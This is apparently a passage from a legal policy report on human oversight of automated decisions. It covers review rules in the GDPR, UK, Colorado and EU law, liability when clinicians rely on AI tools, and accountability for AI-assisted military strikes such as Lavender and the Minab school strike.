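- "does not default to the system output"; and
- has access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

Colorado's older rule on facial recognition used the same phrase but required only training and authority. The refusal in the stroke patient's case clearly fails the new definition, because the therapist's note was primary evidence and was available.

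The definition also depends on the developer. A reviewer can hardly understand a tool's limitations if the company that built it keeps them quiet, so the act makes developers give deployers a description of known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review. The developer in the stroke case would have had to disclose that its summaries sometimes omit therapists' notes. (The act also divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits.)

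The duty is much narrower than the definition. A deployer must offer meaningful review only after an adverse decision, if the person asks for it, and "to the extent commercially reasonable". This doesn't prevent the deployer from making the first decision hastily. If people request these reviews as rarely as they appeal insurance refusals, most hasty decisions will stand.

Even this does not seem to apply to the insurer. The act covers insurance in principle, but it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to an earlier Colorado statute. That statute concerns unfair discrimination through data and algorithms, not the quality of individual reviews. The act also exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, including health insurers, except in employment decisions.

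Another exclusion shows how hard it is to define the risky part of a tool. The act does not cover software that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The insurer's tool does not qualify for this exclusion because it also recommends refusal. The summary caused most of the harm in the stroke case, yet if the developer removed only the recommendation, the tool could fall outside the act. The therapist's note would still be missing, and the physician might well refuse the care anyway.

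### Colorado's unfinished rules

California's regulations exclude decisions with real human involvement. The law firm ZwillGen points out that Colorado's act has no such blanket exclusion. The act applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. ZwillGen thinks a company might still fall outside the act if its reviewers check every output alongside the underlying information and apply their own judgment.

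How hard that would be depends on rules the state attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes a first draft in August and a comment period that ran until at least October 26. The office issued a revised draft on October 6 and had not yet issued final rules when it held its hearing on October 26.

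Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects to the revised draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Under that draft, the state presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the individual, the decision-maker looked at it, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate tool.

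That is true, for the reason already given about SCHUFA, and it would be a strong objection to treating agreement as proof. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and only the company has any. A company whose reviewers read the files can keep a record that they did. Being covered by the law also has fairly mild consequences, since the company mainly has to give notices, correct data and offer a review on request.

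Crenshaw also complains that the draft rule on meaningful review goes beyond the statute, which Crenshaw reads as requiring only a trained individual with authority to override. But the Colorado General Assembly's text also includes provisions on the primary evidence, information about the tool's limitations and a ban on defaulting to the output. If the attorney general accepted the Chamber's reading, "meaningful" review would mean little more than it does in the facial recognition law. Consumer groups pushed for stricter requirements, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified at the October hearing.

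Enforcement will probably be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, individuals gain no new right to sue, and until 2030 companies generally have 60 days to fix a violation before the state acts. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The court challenge in Colorado concerned the state's broader AI Act of 2024, which this act replaced. The AI company xAI sued, and the federal Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* reports that a federal court order of April 27 blocked enforcement. The governor signed the replacement less than three weeks later. The new act drops the old one's duty of reasonable care and its compulsory impact assessments, so the earlier order is a poor guide to whether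 the duty to offer human review would survive a challenge.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. These systems include AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI that forms part of certain regulated products. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

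For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally forbids action until at least two competent people have separately verified the match. This may not prevent wrongful arrests like those in Detroit and New York, because two people who compare the same pair of similar faces can easily make the same mistake. National or EU law may exempt the police from the two-person rule where it would be disproportionate.

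Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, where those logs are under their control.

These duties were due to start for the listed uses on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them that summer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems for listed uses that are already on the market by the new date come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore buy a tool in November 2027 and use it unmodified for years without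 any duty under Article 26, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to its decisions.

### The insurer's physician under six tests

Several of these laws would not apply to an American insurer, and the AI Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but does not clearly include the approval of treatment. The table therefore shows how each test would apply to the refusal in the stroke patient's case if the law covered it. The Colorado entry covers whether the physician's original review would have met the act's definition.

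| Test | Time | Information | Competence | Authority | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No minimum, but haste is evidence of token review | Probably fails, because the physician did not consider all the relevant data | Passes | Passes | The insurer needs evidence of real involvement |
| UK Act of 2025 | No minimum | Unclear, though the heavy reliance on a summary counts against the insurer | Probably passes | Passes | The test itself sets no rule |
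| California's automated decision rules | No minimum | Fails, because the physician did not analyse the file | Arguable | Passes | The test itself sets no rule |
| California's SB 1120 | No minimum | Probably fails, although the summary gives the insurer an argument | Passes | Passes | Written reasons and a named professional |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No minimum | Fails on both the evidence and the tool's limitations | Depends on training in this kind of review | Passes | Compliance records for three years |
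| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No minimum, though "support" might include time | Fails, because nobody explained the tool's limitations | Doubtful without training on the tool | Passes | System logs for at least six months |

The physician passes every test of authority, since nothing stops the physician from rejecting a recommendation. Granting that authority costs the insurer little, but longer reviews are expensive, and none of the six tests sets a minimum time. Spending only four minutes on a case might help persuade a judge that the review was a token gesture, but an insurer planning its staffing cannot look up how many minutes the law requires. Legislators may have had good reason not to set a minimum, since a simple request needs less time than a stroke patient's file and a fixed minimum would soon become the standard allowance.

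The tests also differ in whether they depend on what a reviewer does or only on what the reviewer is able and allowed to do. The Amsterdam court looked at the reviewer's conduct when it applied Article 22 of the GDPR. The UK's wording also suggests a test of conduct, because it refers to involvement in taking the decision. SB 1120 requires the physician to review and consider particular things, and Colorado's definition requires the reviewer to consider evidence and not to default to the output. California's automated decision rules require the reviewer to analyse the information and also to have knowledge and authority.

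Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act mostly require software that a person can oversee and a suitable person to oversee it. They do not generally require that person to examine any particular case. Colorado's facial recognition law is similar. An organisation could satisfy rules like these even if its well-trained reviewer never used their power to override the software.

Rules about conduct are harder to evade but also harder to enforce, because someone has to find out what the reviewer did. The records these laws require are mostly about the software. The Colorado General Assembly gives version numbers and change logs as examples of such records, and the AI Act's logs come from the system. These records would not necessarily show whether a physician had opened a patient's file. The public learned about Cigna's 1.2 seconds from internal documents that reached reporters, not from records the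 law required the company to publish. Colorado may improve on this. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft of the state's rules would have made human review a staffed and documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible.

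## Who is liable when a professional relies on AI?

Laws on human review can give a patient a notice, an explanation or a second look, but not compensation for an injury such as a broken hip. To get compensation, an injured person usually has to sue, most likely for negligence or product liability.

In a negligence case, the injured person must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a hospital physician doubles a patient's dose of a drug on the advice of an AI tool, and the drug harms the patient's kidneys. The physician owed the patient a duty of care, and breached it if a competent physician in the same specialty would have acted differently, a test lawyers call the standard of care. The patient must also show that the ordinary dose would probably have left the kidneys unharmed, and that the injury led to losses such as medical bills. Duty is harder to establish for the insurer's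 physician in the stroke case, because American courts disagree about whether a doctor who only reviews claims owes the patient one.

Product liability depends on the condition of the product, so a company that sells a defective product can owe compensation even if it took every possible care. Lawyers call this strict liability. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect if the instructions leave out a risk. A dosing tool whose training data included few people with weak kidneys might have a design defect. If the developer knew about the problem and told nobody, the missing warning could also be a defect. American courts often judge designs and warnings by asking what a reasonable maker would have done, which makes strict liability more like negligence than its name suggests.

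### Eight outcomes for one physician

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out what malpractice law, which applies negligence to professionals, means for a physician who receives AI advice. Liability depends on whether the tool recommends standard or novel care, whether that recommendation is correct, and whether the physician follows it. The table applies their scheme to the dosing case. The ordinary dose is standard care, the double dose is novel, and the wrong dose always injures the patient.

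| The tool recommends | The advice is | The physician | The patient | Is the physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dose | Right | Follows it | Recovers | No |
| Ordinary dose | Right | Rejects it | Suffers an injury | Probably |
| Ordinary dose | Wrong | Follows it | Suffers an injury | Probably not |
| Ordinary dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Recovers | No |
| Double dose | Right | Follows it | Recovers | No |
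| Double dose | Right | Rejects it | Suffers an injury | Probably not |
| Double dose | Wrong | Follows it | Suffers an injury | Probably |
| Double dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Recovers | No |

As the last column shows, a physician who always gives the ordinary dose is probably safe from liability, whatever the tool recommends and whatever happens to the patient. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes a warning from Price and his co-authors that physicians who fear liability may therefore reject better advice, "in some cases to patients' detriment".

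The harm to patients could be large. Suppose the tool recommends the double dose for 100 patients and is right for 90 of them. A physician who always follows it injures 10 patients and could lose 10 lawsuits, while one who always gives the ordinary dose leaves 90 patients worse off and would probably lose none.

These are predictions from general principles. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that there is still little case law on duty, causation or the division of liability when AI tools injure patients.

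### When following the tool becomes standard care

Two of the eight results could change if following the tool becomes the standard of care, as Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau have suggested it will. A physician who doubles the dose because the tool wrongly advised it would then have a good defence, and one who rejects the tool's correct advice might have no defence.

The law will probably protect physicians who follow an AI tool before it penalizes those who don't. In many states, a physician is not negligent for choosing a treatment that a respectable minority of the profession accepts. Once a respectable minority follows the tool, those physicians are fairly safe from liability, but physicians who keep to the ordinary dose also stay safe until hardly anyone agrees with them. The law might therefore leave physicians free to use their own judgment for some years before it pushes them towards the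 tool. Mock jurors have judged radiologists harshly for missing what an AI had found, which suggests that some of this pressure already exists.

Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that failing to ask patients about health advice they got from a chatbot could come to count as malpractice, because a patient may have stopped taking a prescribed drug on a chatbot's recommendation. They cite a poll in which about a third of American adults had consulted a chatbot about their health in the past year. They also think that physicians may eventually be liable for not consulting AI themselves.

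None of this settles how carefully a professional must check AI advice. Company law has dealt with a similar problem for longer. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, explains that Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts they chose with reasonable care, while a German court required directors to check for themselves that an expert's opinion was plausible. Langenbucher points out that both rules assume a director can question the expert, which is hardly possible with an AI system that nobody can interpret. In medicine, a plausibility check would still catch a tenfold overdose, but probably not a dose slightly too high for one patient's kidneys.

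### Price's case against relying on the physician

Nicholson Price, who co-wrote the 2019 article, has since concluded that the physician is the wrong person to rely on. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) describes three places where someone can check a medical tool: a central body such as the FDA, the hospital that adopts the tool, and the bedside. Much of the work falls to the clinician at the bedside. Price argues that the idea of the physician's final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice".

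*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) recounts Price's example of an algorithm that looked for pneumonia in X-rays. It worked well in the hospital where its developers built it but failed in others, because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A physician at a second hospital would see only a confident diagnosis of one patient. Comparing the algorithm's results across hospitals would reveal the fault, but a physician can't do that at the bedside.

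Price also argues that the right physician to check an AI's answers is often unavailable. In an interview with Michigan Law, he describes a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers, so it would be useless in places that don't have one.

While clinicians stay in the loop, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give them limited, clearly defined tasks and the training to perform them. In the long run, he wants developers to test tools with little or no clinical supervision, and experts to audit random samples of the results. This seems right for errors like the pneumonia algorithm's, but it is a weaker reason to excuse a physician who overlooks something at the bedside, such as a stroke patient's obvious inability to stand.

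If the physician is not liable for an injury, the patient is compensated only if someone else has to pay. Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that happen within them. Liability would shift to the developer if it withheld information the hospital needed to adapt and monitor the tool, which would give developers a good reason to disclose that information. But the proposal covers only negligent injuries, so a patient harmed by a tool despite everyone's reasonable care would still get no compensation.

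### How hospitals and developers can escape

A hospital must normally pay for its employees' negligence, but many physicians in American hospitals are independent contractors. A patient harmed by a contractor's negligence can still sue the hospital if it presented the physician as its own and the patient reasonably believed it. The patient could also argue that the hospital chose the AI tool carelessly, since hospitals already have a duty to check the competence of the physicians they admit to their staff. Courts might not extend that duty to software. Negligence also depends partly on what comparable hospitals do, so a hospital that never tested its tool could argue in its defense that the others hadn't either.

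Developers can protect themselves by contract. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, in which a clinic used a developer's software in a programme to prevent heart disease. The licence gave the clinic final responsibility for reading scans and making diagnoses, so the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters. A contract between two companies would not ordinarily remove the claim of a patient who had not signed it, but this one had much the same effect because the court used it to decide who was responsible for diagnosis. The firm advises developers to make clear in their marketing and training that their tools do not replace a doctor's judgment.

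Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people in the loop can act as "liability shields" for developers. The more a product depends on someone to supervise it, the more often the developer can blame that person's mistake. Tschider wants a statute to move liability to the people outside the loop who design, test and manage the tool.

The learned intermediary doctrine, a rule from drug law, may give developers further protection. Under this doctrine, a drug company that adequately warns the prescribing physician has no separate duty to warn the patient, because the physician knows the patient and can weigh the risks. Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may also cover an AI tool that advises a physician. It would not cover a chatbot that advises patients directly, since no physician acts as an intermediary.

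The doctrine applies only to claims about missing warnings, so a patient could still argue that the tool's design was defective. It also requires the developer to have warned the physician adequately. The insurer's tool did not disclose that the therapists' notes were missing, so its developer could hardly rely on the doctrine. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that the doctrine's reasoning fails for language models, because a physician is less able than the developer to spot invented evidence in a model's fluent text.

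Even without these defences, a defect is hard to prove. One wrong dose does not show that a tool is defective, since a good tool will sometimes be wrong. The patient may need the tool's test results and records of other cases, which the developer holds. Several people also acted between the tool's output and the injury, and any of them may have caused the harm. Many courts have not treated medical software as a product, reasoning that it only gives advice and a physician decides. The reviewer's presence can therefore prevent a patient from bringing a product liability claim at all.

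Courts have been more open to claims against consumer chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product for purposes of a design defect claim. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that a case about health advice from ChatGPT, *Winters v. OpenAI*, combines product liability with California's new statutes on AI in health care. If such cases succeed while claims over physicians' tools keep failing, developers will have good reason to put a physician between the tool and the patient, even if the physician has no time to check the tool's output.

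Federal law adds one more obstacle for a few products. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a medical device that passed the FDA's strictest review. Hardly any AI devices have gone through that review. Most reached the market through a quicker process that does not give their makers this protection.

### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose the patient with damaged kidneys overcomes all these obstacles. A jury sets the loss at $100,000 and finds the physician 40% at fault, the hospital 30% and the developer 30%. The developer has gone out of business and cannot pay.

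Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The patient collects $40,000 from the physician and $30,000 from the hospital, and never sees the remaining $30,000. Under joint and several liability, each party owes the patient the whole amount until someone has paid it, and the parties then settle up among themselves. If the physician and the hospital split the developer's share in proportion to their own fault, the payments look like this:

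| Rule | Physician pays | Hospital pays | Developer pays | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $40,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several | About $57,000 | About $43,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The liability rule determines who bears the risk that a developer cannot pay. Joint and several liability seems fairer to the patient, who was not at fault and did not choose the developer. But under that rule, a physician who was only 5% at fault could owe the full $100,000 if nobody else could pay. Many American states have abolished or restricted the rule for that reason. A hospital is better placed to bear the risk, since it can check a developer's finances and insurance before buying the tool.

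Contracts can change who pays without changing what the patient receives. Suppose the developer is solvent, but the hospital agreed in the licence to indemnify it (cover whatever it has to pay). The patient still recovers $100,000 under either rule. The hospital pays $60,000 and the developer pays nothing, so the developer loses no money by leaving the tool as it is, even though it could have fixed it.

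### What changes in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market or enter service from December 9, 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive expressly counts software as a product, so a European developer cannot avoid strict liability by arguing that it only sold advice. A hospital that builds a tool for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

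A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product is defective.
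- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the injured person shows that what the court is to presume is likely.

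The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge during the time it controlled the product was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove that defence. The mandatory safety rules might eventually include the AI Act's postponed requirement for human oversight.

Another provision keeps the developer fully liable to the patient even when someone else's mistake, such as a physician's careless approval, contributed to the harm, and a further one bars the developer from limiting that liability by contract. In the kidney case, a solvent developer of a defective tool would owe the patient the whole $100,000 despite being only 30% at fault. Neither provision helps the patient if the developer is bankrupt, although the patient can sue the importer if the developer is based outside the EU.

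The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. A person who loses unemployment benefits because of a false fraud accusation would have to rely on other law.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in an October debate, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. No new proposal has replaced the directive.

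Reviving the 2022 proposal in the same form would do little for people harmed by AI-assisted decisions. The proposal would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. But a recital excluded cases in which the system only gave advice and a person made the decision, on the grounds that such harm is no harder to trace than harm without AI. The stroke case suggests that it can be harder, because tracing the refusal to the missing note, rather than just to the physician's signature, requires evidence about the tool.

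### What changes in the United States

California's Assembly Bill 316, in effect since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. The law matters more for systems that act by themselves than for decision support tools, because the developer of a decision support tool can blame the physician who made the decision without claiming that the tool acted autonomously.

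Colorado's new act on automated decisions divides fault between developers and deployers when a decision breaks anti-discrimination law. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, a developer can be liable if the deployer used the tool as intended and the tool materially influenced the decision. Deployers are responsible for their own decisions and for unintended uses. The act also voids indemnity clauses that would shift this liability.

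In the kidney example, a ban on indemnity would require the developer, if solvent, to pay its own $30,000 share. But Colorado also rules out joint and several liability, so if the developer went bankrupt, the victim would lose that share. The act does not help patients with physical injuries, because its division of fault applies only to discrimination.

*Mobley v. Workday* may do more to make vendors liable for their tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and none of them hired him. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable under federal discrimination law as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants. The judge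 rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. Sunil (2026), in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, reports that the case will go ahead with claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

The ruling on agency takes the opposite approach from the learned intermediary doctrine. A vendor that takes over part of a customer's decision can be directly liable to the people affected, even though the customer remains responsible. The ruling would be hard to apply to the kidney case, because the discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents, while a negligence claim against a developer still requires a duty of care.

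### Strict liability or a clearer duty of care

Nanda Min Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, would keep negligence but make it more precise. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, starts from a formula by the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Htin argues that the formula fails for AI because nobody can define B. If a hospital buys a tool to find tumours that doctors cannot see, asking a doctor to verify its findings demands the impossible, and B approaches infinity.

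The formula works better than Htin suggests. Suppose the dosing tool makes 100,000 recommendations a year and overlooks kidney disease, which leads to ten injuries of $100,000 each. The developer could prevent this $1 million in expected harm by fixing the flaw for $200,000, so leaving it in place is negligent. Checking a recommendation against the full chart costs $50 of a physician's time and has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing an injury. Each check saves $10 on average, so skipping it is not negligent. But suppose the developer warns physicians that all the injuries occur among the 1,000 patients with kidney disease. For those patients, the chance is one in 100 and a check saves $1,000 on average, so skipping it is negligent.

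If checking really is impossible, the doctor is not negligent under the formula. The court should then ask which precautions the hospital and the developer could have taken. Htin accepts much of this and cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The harder problem is that patients and courts rarely know the numbers the formula requires.

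Htin proposes three duties to make liability easier to establish. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can actually do, for example by showing when the tool is uncertain and training staff on its failures. Developers would have to show that their tools are robust. If a tool caused a harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Deployers and developers would both have to monitor the tool after its release and report failures.

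The case for strict liability is that patients don't have to find out what a better tool would have cost. In the dosing example, a developer that expects to pay $1 million a year for its flaw will spend the $200,000 to fix it, whether or not any patient learns that the fix exists. Under ordinary negligence, a developer that keeps its tests secret may pay nothing. Htin's presumption would narrow this difference only for unexplained harm, so it would not cover the kidney injuries, which have a simple explanation.

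The two rules also treat unavoidable harm differently. Suppose the repaired tool still injures one patient a year, and preventing that injury would cost $5 million. Under Htin's rule, the patient gets nothing, because nobody is negligent for leaving the risk in place. If developers had to pay for every injury their tools caused, the patient would receive $100,000, and the developer still would not spend $5 million on prevention. Actual product liability law is less generous, since the European directive would require this patient to show that the tool was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one injury in 100,000 recommendations might not be enough.

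Htin objects that strict liability would make developers pay for customers' misuse, threaten open-source software, and work poorly for systems that change after they are sold. The European directive addresses much of this. It exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, ties its assessment of safety to reasonably foreseeable use, and covers updates that the manufacturer controls. The first objection still has some force, since a developer must pay a patient in full even when a careless hospital contributed to the harm, and then try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

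Some of the duties Htin proposes for deployers could also backfire. Htin would treat a high-stakes system as defective if it lacked steps that slow people down and its users became complacent as a result. One suggested step is for judges to write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. But the experiment with veterinary radiologists showed that this step also leads people to reject good advice, so a court that required it could increase errors when the tool is very accurate.

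Htin's defence for developers who follow a recognised standard raises a similar problem to nominal review, because a company could complete every document in a risk framework and still sell a tool that drops therapists' notes. Htin treats compliance as initial evidence of reasonable care, which a patient should be able to rebut with evidence of a known flaw. If the developer's risk assessment recorded the missing notes and the developer sold the tool without a warning, the assessment would probably be the patient's best evidence.

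## Who answers for a military strike planned with AI?

Unlike an injured patient, who can sue the hospital, a family whose home a foreign army destroys by mistake can rarely sue anyone, because courts generally refuse to hear claims against foreign states over acts of war. International law can punish the officer who approved the strike, punish that officer's commander, or hold the state responsible. All three routes can fail if the officer honestly believed a tool's incorrect output.

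### How targeting tools work

A targeting support tool helps an army decide what to attack. It gathers material such as satellite images, drone footage, intercepted calls and intelligence reports, compares people or buildings with a profile of what the army is looking for, and lists the closest matches as possible targets. Analysts check the list, and an officer decides whether to attack.

These tools differ from the autonomous weapons in Sparrow's argument because a person decides whether to attack, but the difference may be small in practice. Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that both kinds of system propose targets in much the same way until the moment of attack. An army could turn some of these tools into autonomous weapons by removing the approval step.

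### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed accounts concern Gospel and Lavender, two systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Gospel suggests buildings as targets, and Lavender suggests people. Much of what the public knows about them comes from the magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, which relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) summarises the reporting on Lavender, which scores Palestinians from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble known militants, using signs such as shared WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of phone or address. Anyone above a threshold becomes a potential target. Lavender initially marked as many as 37,000 men, and about 10% of its identifications were reportedly wrong. Analysts often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was male.

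If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were not militants, and one person could have reviewed the whole list in just over 200 hours. Checking a target's sex cannot show whether a man is a militant, so this review would have left those errors in place.

The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant. One intelligence officer said the numbers "changed all the time" for that reason. Whoever set the threshold in effect decided how many civilians the list would contain, without taking part in any attack.

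The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. No court has settled the dispute. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an army can require independent examination while its officers spend only 20 seconds on it.

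Some strikes planned with AI involve no mistake about the target. Scharf and Bazzy write that in late 2023, Israel used an AI tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, from his phone calls. The military approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The legal question is proportionality, which is whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage. People who had been warned made that judgment, and they can answer for it as they could have before AI.

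### The school at Minab

The main American tool is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that it supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. The 86-second figure doesn't measure how long each review took, because many teams work at once and planners choose some targets long in advance. Still, former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up.

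On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The sources on AI's role in the strike vary widely in authority. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes the military confirming that it used AI tools in the campaign. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports the findings of a United Nations mission. The most specific claims come from a Bloomberg investigation, which Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That title overstates the claims, since AI was only one of several causes.

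| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The military used AI tools to sift data during the campaign | The US military | Official statement |
| The strike killed 157 people, and there are grounds to believe it was a war crime | A UN mission | Official finding, but not a court's verdict |
| Maven recommended the school site as a target | Bloomberg | Press report |
| Flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI contributed | Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review | Press report |
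| A person made the final decision | David Petraeus, a retired US general | Opinion |

Petraeus is probably right, but the officer who made the decision may still have had little chance to notice the error.

The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that by September, US Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, though the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. An automated check helps only if it uses different information from the analysis it is checking. Two tools that rely on the same outdated photograph will probably make the same mistake, much as the witness in Detroit picked out the face that the software had already found.

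### An honest mistake under three kinds of law

Scharf and Bazzy begin with an invented case. An AI tool marks a building in a busy neighbourhood as a weapons store because of its size, its heat and the activity around it. Within minutes, missiles destroy the building, which was actually a shelter for displaced families. Suppose an officer had approved the recommendation in good faith.

Prosecuting the officer for a war crime would normally require proof of intent or knowledge. The officer meant to destroy the building but believed it held weapons, so did not mean to attack civilians. Heller (2023) notes that recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is sometimes enough under customary international law, but carelessness is not. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, even an unreasonable mistake is a defence if it means the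 officer lacked the required intent. An officer who barely looks at the file may therefore have a better defence than one who studies it, sees signs of families and approves the strike anyway.

Knowing the tool's error rate doesn't make intent much easier to prove. Suppose the tool is wrong one time in ten and an officer approves 100 strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 targets are correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. The officer can be practically certain that some strikes will hit the wrong people and still believe that each one is probably lawful. Prosecutors have to prove intent for a particular attack, and a 10% doubt about one building is hard to present as an intention to kill civilians. A charge of recklessness would be stronger against a commander who knew the error rate and approved the whole list.

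Command responsibility looks more promising because it covers negligence, but it requires a crime by a subordinate. Commanders are criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes, or were about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes. The officer's honest mistake was not a crime, and the tool did not commit one either, since it has no intentions.

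A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not anyone can prove an individual's guilt. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that AI does not weaken this responsibility, because a commander must still authorise the weapon. But the state is liable only if it broke the law. Attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, but if they do so and make a reasonable mistake, the strike may be lawful however many people it kills. If the strike relied on images that were years old or on a nominal human review, the state probably failed to take those precautions. Even then, the claim usually belongs to another state, and the victims may never receive any money.

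If Bloomberg's account of Minab is right, the failures there were mostly organisational. Whoever cut the staff or let the images go out of date may have had nothing to do with the strike. Individual criminal law is poorly suited to failures of this kind, and state responsibility is a better fit.

### Digital subordinates

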